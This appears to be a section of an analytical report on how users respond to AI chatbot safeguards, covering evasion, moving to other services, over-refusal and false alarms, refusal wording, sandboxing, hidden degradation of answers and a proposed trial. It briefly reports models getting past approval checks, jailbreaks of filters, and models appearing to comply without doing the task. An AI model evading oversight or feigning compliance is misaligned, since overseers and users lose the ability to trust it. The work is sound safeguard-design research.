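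The second difference is how similar the substitute is. Heroin was cheap and gave OxyContin users much the same effect. People who would have used gas apparently didn't regard other methods as equivalent. Chatbots look more like OxyContin in this respect, unless every major chatbot refuses the request and the nearest substitute is an open-weight model that the user has to set up.

The substitute that users switch to when they dislike a safeguard may be more or less dangerous than the original. A fraudster who moves to a weaker model may write slightly less convincing emails, which reduces the harm, but a lonely teenager who moves to a less careful companion app faces more harm. The danger can also change over time, as it did when fentanyl entered the heroin supply. Open-weight models may be too weak to help with a serious cyberattack this year but good enough next year.

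### Adding up the harm

A calculation with invented numbers shows how these differences combine. Suppose people make 1,000 attempts to use a chatbot for harm, and each would cause 1 unit of harm if nothing blocked it. The company adds a filter that would prevent all of this harm if nobody changed their behavior in response.

| Reaction | Attempts | Harm per attempt | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
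| Stop | 600 | 0 | 0 |
| Evade the filter | 250 | 1 | 250 |
| Move to another service | 150 | 1.5 | 225 |
| All | 1,000 | | 475 |

The filter was supposed to prevent all 1,000 units of harm but prevents 525, leaving 475, so *f* is −0.475. It still prevents more than half of the harm, even though people have beaten or avoided it 400 times.

The other service is 50% more harmful in this example, but that adds only 75 units of harm. For the filter to do no good, the 150 attempts that moved would have to cause 750 units, making the other service five times as harmful as the original. A difference that large could occur with a drug, and perhaps with a teenager in crisis, but it is harder to imagine with a fraudster's emails.

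Most users never attempt anything harmful, but they can still cause harm through carelessness, for example by running code they haven't checked. Suppose this carelessness causes 2,000 units of harm. If the filter makes these people feel safer and they become 5% more careless, they cause another 100 units, and the net gain drops from 525 to 425. An increase of about 26% would cancel the gain. Because there are so many ordinary users, a slight change in how careful they are can matter more than the extra danger of the other service.

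The calculation leaves out people the filter blocks by mistake, such as the woman who wanted a drawing of her surgical scar. A filter could reduce harm overall and still not be worth having if it blocked enough people like her.

### When the most dangerous people get through

The example treats every attempt as equally harmful. That is reasonable for suicide, where each death prevented saves one life, but it is a poor assumption for crimes that people might commit with AI, since one competent attacker could do more damage than hundreds of curious teenagers.

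Suppose instead that 100 of the 1,000 attempts would cause 5.5 units of harm each and the other 900 would cause half a unit each. The total is still 1,000 units. The filter still stops 600 attempts, but now all 100 of the dangerous ones are among the 250 that evade it.

The evaders cause 625 units of harm and those who move cause about 113, so harm falls only to about 738. The filter stops exactly as many attempts as in the first version but prevents half as much harm, and none of the harm from the dangerous hundred. A company that reported only the share of attempts stopped would report 60% both times. Ordinary users would also now need to become only about 13% more careless to cancel the gain.

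The most dangerous people may also be the most determined to beat a safeguard. The drivers who most needed a seat belt device were among the most likely to resist it, and people who expect a large reward from a crime have more reason to keep trying. But many persistent jailbreakers only want fun or prize money, and some people who want to do serious harm are impatient or incompetent and give up early. If enough dangerous people give up early, a filter could prevent more harm than the share of attempts it stops would suggest.

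### Measurements and guesses for AI

Researchers have measured only parts of this calculation for AI products, mostly in studies described earlier.

| Quantity | Invented value | Evidence from AI products |
|---|---|---|
| People who stop | 60% | Not measured. In public chat logs, 86% of refusals ended the conversation, but some users started again or went elsewhere |
| People who evade | 25% | Partly measured. About 2% of refusals led to an attempted jailbreak in the same conversation, whether or not it worked |
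| People who move | 15% | A guess |
| Harm at the other service | 1.5 times | A guess. Researchers have measured how far open-weight models lag in ability, not how much harm people do with them |
| Extra carelessness | 5% | A guess for filters. For coding agents there is a very rough estimate of how much users offset an automatic check |
| Whether evaders are more dangerous | Yes, in the second version | A guess |

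Replacing the 25% in the example with the 2% would be a mistake, because many of the refused messages in those logs were probably harmless, and people who intend serious harm may well try harder.

The most important gap is that chat logs don't record whether a user stopped or moved to the other service. Suppose that half of the 600 people who seemed to stop in the first version had moved. Then 300 would stop, 250 would evade and 450 would move. Total harm would be 925 units, so the filter would be preventing less than a tenth of the harm, even though it appeared to prevent more than half.

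## How should safeguards be designed if users will react to them?

A company designing a safeguard chooses which requests to refuse, what the user sees and what the user can do next. Each of these choices may change how users react. Most of the evidence on these choices is about how annoyed users get, which is easier to measure than evasion or harm.

### Fewer false alarms

Anthropic reported in early 2025 that a new set of filters had increased refusals in its ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. A year later it reported a rate of 0.05% for an improved version. Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests from different people, 100 of them for dangerous help, and either version catches 95 of those. If the two versions block harmless requests at the reported rates, the first would block about 3,800 innocent people and the second about 500. If 2% of those people then tried a jailbreak,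 that would be 76 people with the first version and 10 with the second. The improved version would still block about five harmless requests for every dangerous one, because harmless requests are so much more common.

Companies accept far more false alarms in the fields where they fear the most harm. Anthropic found that Fable 5, released in June 2026, very rarely refused harmless requests on ordinary topics. But at launch, the company blocked it from answering almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026). *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on a test of graduate-level science questions fell from 93% to 56% when blocked questions counted as failures.

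An August update cut these biology interventions by about 85%, mainly for everyday questions such as what a lab result means. For the next version, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports about 60% fewer interventions by the cybersecurity filters per Claude Code session. Part of that drop came from a policy change that allowed the model to look for software flaws. Both reductions started from a very high level, and Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5.1's filters still trigger more often than those of its Opus 5 model.

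More precise filters may help attackers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that its filters block on purpose. A small gap in the filters usually lets through only requests in this margin, so an attacker gains nothing dangerous. With a narrower margin, the same gap could let through something harmful. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 shows the same trade-off, as it refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than the previous version but also refused more harmless ones. Anthropic has found no critical jailbreak of Fable 5.1 since it made the filters more precise, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that none exists.

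When a company tightens a safeguard to stop skilled evaders, it can also inconvenience ordinary users. In June 2026 Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software flaws that its filters should have kept it from discussing. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks their method more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding, so programmers are interrupted more often. The benefit was small, because several weaker models could find the same flaws. Skilled attackers can also try another method.

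*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 230 publications and records about a similar contest, between researchers who use AI to write papers and the journals and conferences that assess them. It concludes that safeguards move risk and work from one group to another. It also finds much less direct evidence on how people adapt to new rules than on the rules themselves, and research on chatbot safeguards has the same gap.

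### Better ways to refuse

A company can make even a justified refusal less irritating. *As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies that compared a brief refusal that gave no reason with three fuller kinds. Participants found the brief refusal the most frustrating and the least useful. They generally liked refusals that steered them towards something else.

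*Let Them Down Easy!* tested partial answers, which give general information without usable details. 480 Americans rated 3,840 responses to requests such as one for classic jokes. Participants had to imagine either an innocent motive or a harmful one, such as wanting to turn the jokes against a particular group. Partial answers lowered ratings, compared with full answers, less than half as much as flat refusals did. Explanations and redirection fell in between.

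People still preferred full answers, even when their imagined motive was harmful. But they were only pretending, and each person saw only one reply to each request. Less frustration is a benefit in itself for people with innocent requests, but it isn't evidence that people evade safeguards less.

The partial answers in the experiment were also deliberately vague and didn't state that anything had been left out. Ruth, the programmer, could mistake a vague list of security checks for a complete one and tell her client that the shop is safe. Some newer models already do something similar. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) asked models to repeat text from Wikipedia, and found that GPT-5 and similar models sometimes appeared to comply without doing what the user had asked.

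A chatbot could avoid this by stating what it has left out. Users would probably like it somewhat less, since people in the experiment preferred a vague partial answer to redirection, in which the chatbot openly declines and then offers something related. Stating the omission still seems worthwhile when somebody might act on the answer.

Explaining refusals does less to satisfy users when refusals are frequent. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, 599 people each rated 18 responses. When two of the 18 were refusals, adding a reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. When four were refusals, it rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be due to chance. The reasons cited missing or conflicting information, so safety reasons might work differently.

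The same experiment is mildly reassuring about the risk that refusals make users careless. People who saw the AI refuse some questions did not judge its other answers to be more accurate. If refusals worked like warnings on false headlines, these people should have trusted the other answers more.

Companies have changed the wording of refusals a great deal. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found apologies in 94% of GPT-4o's refusals, 40% of GPT-5's and 4% of GPT-5.3's. But repetition may matter more than politeness. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that when a chatbot repeats a refusal word for word, users either escalate or stop talking to it. The paper recommends acknowledging what the person wants and offering an alternative.

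What happens to someone in a crisis after the conversation matters far more than how the conversation felt. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) tested how chatbots respond when a user with suicidal thoughts turns down a suggestion to seek help. It concludes that the best response is still unknown because no experiment has tested how each response affects whether people seek help.

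### Fewer interruptions

Web browsers have dealt with ignored warnings for much longer than AI products have. When a browser can't confirm that a connection is secure, it warns the user that somebody may be intercepting it. Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt reported in 2013 that Chrome users clicked past about 70% of these warnings, while Firefox users clicked past 33%.

Felt and colleagues at Google then redesigned Chrome's warning and published the results in 2015. They simplified the language, made the button for going back prominent and put the option to continue behind another link. In a field experiment, the share of people who turned back rose by nearly 30 percentage points. The improvement came from making the safe choice easier to see and click. The team had also wanted people to understand the danger better, but the redesign did not achieve this.

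A design that steers people away this strongly also does so when the warning is wrong. In a 2017 study of more than 300 million Chrome errors, Mustafa Acer and colleagues found that more than half of the errors they could explain came from the user's own device or network. A common cause was a computer clock set to the wrong date. Chrome began telling these users to correct the clock, which solved their problem and removed a reason to ignore the next warning.

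Permission prompts in coding agents could copy both changes by making it easy to ask the agent for a safer method and putting "always allow" behind a second click. But most commands are harmless, so this would slow Ruth down for little benefit unless the company first removed most of the prompts.

A sandbox can do that by limiting which files the agent may change and which internet addresses it may contact. The agent doesn't need to ask permission within those limits. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in its own use of Claude Code. If Ruth normally saw 100 prompts a day, the same reduction would leave her with 16.

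Fewer prompts might make Ruth read the remaining ones more carefully, but probably not carefully enough. Even when fresh, the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment let most dangerous commands through. A sandbox therefore protects her mainly by limiting what a bad command can reach. She also needs to know what it doesn't cover, such as changes that the agent may publish to a client's shop.

Automatic approval reduces prompts further by having another model judge each action. When Anthropic introduced it for Claude Code in March 2026, the company reported that the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could easily be half or double that. The misses may also not be random, since Anthropic found in testing that Fable 5.1 could still sometimes get past approvals and the automatic check. The operating system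 should therefore enforce limits on irreversible actions, so that those limits don't depend on another model's judgement.

Fewer interruptions probably lead people to delegate more, as the rise in finished code changes among teams with the automatic check suggests. More delegation is much of the reason for having the check, and it becomes a problem only if accidents grow faster than useful work or harm someone other than the user. A company can guard against harm to others by keeping a separate approval for actions that affect them, even when users have stopped reviewing other actions.

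### Safeguards that users can't see

People react less to a safeguard they don't notice, as Hedlund's visibility condition implies. Stability control may be an example. A sandbox that runs in the background could have the same advantage without deceiving anybody, as long as its limits are easy to look up. Ruth gets the same work from the agent whether or not she remembers the sandbox is there.

Fable 5 originally had a hidden safeguard of a very different kind. According to a passage from its 319-page safety document quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic would make the model less effective when users asked for help building advanced AI models, and would not tell them. It would do this by, for example, altering their prompts or adjusting the model's internal workings. The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

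Many AI researchers were furious, and Anthropic changed the safeguard one day after the release. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reports that these requests would now visibly go to a less capable model, and that developers who use the model through their own software would get a reason for any refusal. Anthropic apologised, saying it had "made the wrong tradeoff", but kept the restriction.

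In the statement that Willison reported, the company defended secrecy by arguing that people can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, whereas a hidden one can be narrower and raise fewer false alarms. Fortune (2026) also quotes the company's warning that users might see more false alarms as it refined the visible version. So openness can have drawbacks, some of which affect people with harmless requests.

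Secretly degrading a model's answers harms the affected users more than openly refusing to help them. A student who is given degraded code may spend weeks looking for her own mistake, or publish a wrong result. She can't appeal or switch to another product, because she doesn't know that the code was degraded. The deception is most likely to fool the people who are least likely to be a threat, since a well-funded company can run the same task on several models and notice that one does suspiciously badly.

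A hidden limit also gives everyone else a reason to suspect that honest mistakes are deliberate. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* treats the visible filters as frustrating but consistent, and the hidden limit as the harmful part. A company can keep a filter's exact rules secret and still tell users whenever it has blocked or weakened an answer. Telling users this gives attackers some information, but much less than publishing the rules would.

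### Access for people with good reasons

Ruth's client has given her permission to test the login page, but a filter can't tell her request from an attacker's. Explaining who she is may make a refusal more likely. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More* (2026) added claims of professional authority to harmless requests and found that four small open-weight models refused more often. The effect was much weaker in German than in French. A model that accepted such claims could end up helping people it should refuse, because anyone can type that they are a lawyer.

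A company can instead check who the user is. Anthropic sells two versions of the same underlying model. Fable has strict safeguards and is available to everyone, while Mythos has looser ones and is for approved users. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos through two verification programmes, both recently expanded. This access is valuable for people whose work the filters affect. Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 differ only in their safeguards, but Mythos scored 60.9% on one coding test and Fable scored 55.8%.

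A company that can't verify who its users are may have to restrict everyone. On June 12, 2026, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality right away, so it suspended both models for all users. Fable 5 returned on July 1.

There is little public evidence on how many people use or abuse these programmes. OpenAI said in April 2026 that it was expanding its programme to thousands of individual security workers. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, it had only just enrolled its first life scientists, and only American organisations had access. The number of approved users wouldn't show whether a programme works, so a company should also publish how many applicants it rejects, how long applicants wait and how often it withdraws access for misuse.

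Verification also favours people who can easily document their work. A large security company can prove what it does, while Ruth, who works alone, may have only a website and an email from a client. Criminals can steal or buy an approved account, and a dishonest employee may already have one. Limiting each account to what its user's work requires would reduce the damage. For instance, Ruth could get permission to test one named website for a week, after her client had confirmed the job.

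Settings for adults need a different kind of check, one that estimates or verifies age, and it can mistake minors for adults or adults for minors. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that OpenAI's age prediction had at one stage mistaken about 12% of minors for adults. A stricter threshold would let through fewer minors but make more adults prove their age, which can put their personal data at risk. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained images of about 70,000 users' identity documents, which a contractor had been using to review appeals about age.

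Most appeals shouldn't need an identity document. A reviewer could see from the request that the woman who wanted a drawing of her surgical scar is asking for something harmless, whoever she is. Her appeal would also give the company a confirmed false alarm to learn from. Attackers would appeal too, and could use the answers to work out what the filter blocks, so the company might limit how many appeals an account can make, but it should avoid treating a user's appeals as a sign of bad intent.

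### How strict to be

Whether to block a request depends on how likely it is to be harmful and how bad the harm would be. Let *p* be the chance that the request is harmful, *H* the harm it would then cause, and *c* the cost of refusing a harmless one. If blocking a harmful request prevents all of its harm, a company should block when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *c*

If answering a harmful request is ten times as bad as mistakenly refusing a harmless one, blocking makes sense when more than one request in 11 is harmful. The threshold falls to about one in a million if the harm is a million times as bad. This is the argument for Anthropic's initial decision to block almost all biology questions, even though most of the people asking them were students and patients.

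Users' reactions reduce the benefit of blocking, so *H* should be multiplied by 1 + *f*, where *f* is Evans's feedback parameter. If people evade or avoid the filter enough to cancel half its benefit, the first threshold rises from one in 11 to one in six, and the company should block noticeably less. The second rises only to about one in 500,000, so a hard limit still makes sense. A company can therefore worry less about reactions when the possible harm is enormous, unless the few people capable of causing it are also the ones who get past the filter. In that case the company needs a filter that is harder to beat, and blocking more students wouldn't help.

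For minor harms, a milder measure may do more good than a block. A chatbot could ask one question about the purpose of a request, or show a warning that the user can dismiss. Browsers similarly let people click past most security warnings, but not when the website requires browsers to use secure connections. Mild measures fail when they are as easy to ignore as the eight-second chime, so a company should check that they change what people do.

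Companies also need to decide how strongly to respond when somebody gets around a safeguard. Anthropic has proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many harmful tasks it works for, how much skill an attacker needs to use it, and how easy it is to find. The Amazon researchers' method would score low on the first criterion, since weaker models could do the same. It still led to a government order and a filter that interrupts more harmless work, so the response seems to have been out of proportion to the danger.

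This approach has a weakness, because somebody has to estimate *H* and a company may have its own reasons to overestimate it. Anthropic justified its limits on AI development by the danger of speeding up other developers, but its terms also forbid customers to use its models to build competing ones. Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the research group fast.ai, argued in Quiroz-Gutierrez's report that if the worry was AI improving itself, the leading company should stop using its best model for that work and let everyone else use it. Whether or not his plan is a good one, a restriction that also protects the company's business deserves more outside scrutiny than one that costs it money.

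### A trial that follows the users

The government's trial of the seat belt interlock was misleading partly because it used rental cars. A trial of an AI safeguard should therefore use people's own accounts and their own work.

A company that wants to replace a broad filter with a more precise one could test the change by randomly assigning users to keep the broad filter, get the precise filter with brief refusals, or get it with partial answers and a note on what was left out. It should assign people rather than conversations, because many refused users start a new conversation. The trial should last at least six months, since the seat-belt interlock's effect on belt use took many months to shrink.

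The number of blocked requests means little by itself, so reviewers who don't know which filter a user had should also judge a sample of blocked and allowed requests to estimate how many mistakes of each kind the filter makes. The table lists suggested ways to measure the three reactions that this would miss. The starting figures are guesses, and the last column is the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the change.

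| Reaction | How to measure it | Change to detect | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Follow each account across conversations and count users who try to get past a refusal | From 8 to 12 in 10,000 users | 98,000 |
| Displacement | Pay volunteers to share which AI services they use and for what | From 10% to 12% moving a refused task elsewhere | 3,800 |
| Carelessness | Plant harmless mistakes in the answers that volunteers receive and count how many they catch | From 50% to 45% caught | 1,600 |

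The first row is based on one user in 25 meeting a refusal and 2% of those users trying to evade it. A large chatbot company could find 98,000 people per group in an afternoon. The other two measures need volunteers, who would have to agree to more intrusive monitoring and would probably be more law-abiding than average. Researchers should tell volunteers for the carelessness measure that some answers will contain planted mistakes, without saying which, and correct each mistake before anyone relies on it. The warning will make people more careful, but it will do so in every group.

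The company should compare everyone it assigned to each filter, including people who were never refused. A more precise filter refuses fewer innocent people, so the people it does refuse will be more determined on average. If the company looked only at them, the better filter could appear to provoke more evasion. For coding agents, the company should also count accidents per task and in total, because users who delegate more could have fewer accidents per task but more overall.

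Catastrophic misuse is far too rare for a trial of this size to measure, and no company should weaken its protection against biological weapons for a random group of users in order to run one. The company can instead pay experts to attack the filter and record how long they take, what they obtain and whether they could have got it from another model.

Before the trial starts, the company should publish what result would make it drop the new filter. It might accept a small increase in evasion if almost all of it involved harmless requests, but not a fall in the share of planted mistakes that people catch. It should also plan how to respond to each problem. If people with harmless requests evade the filter, the company should make the filter more precise or appeals quicker. If people become careless, it should tell them more plainly what the filter doesn't check, then measure again.
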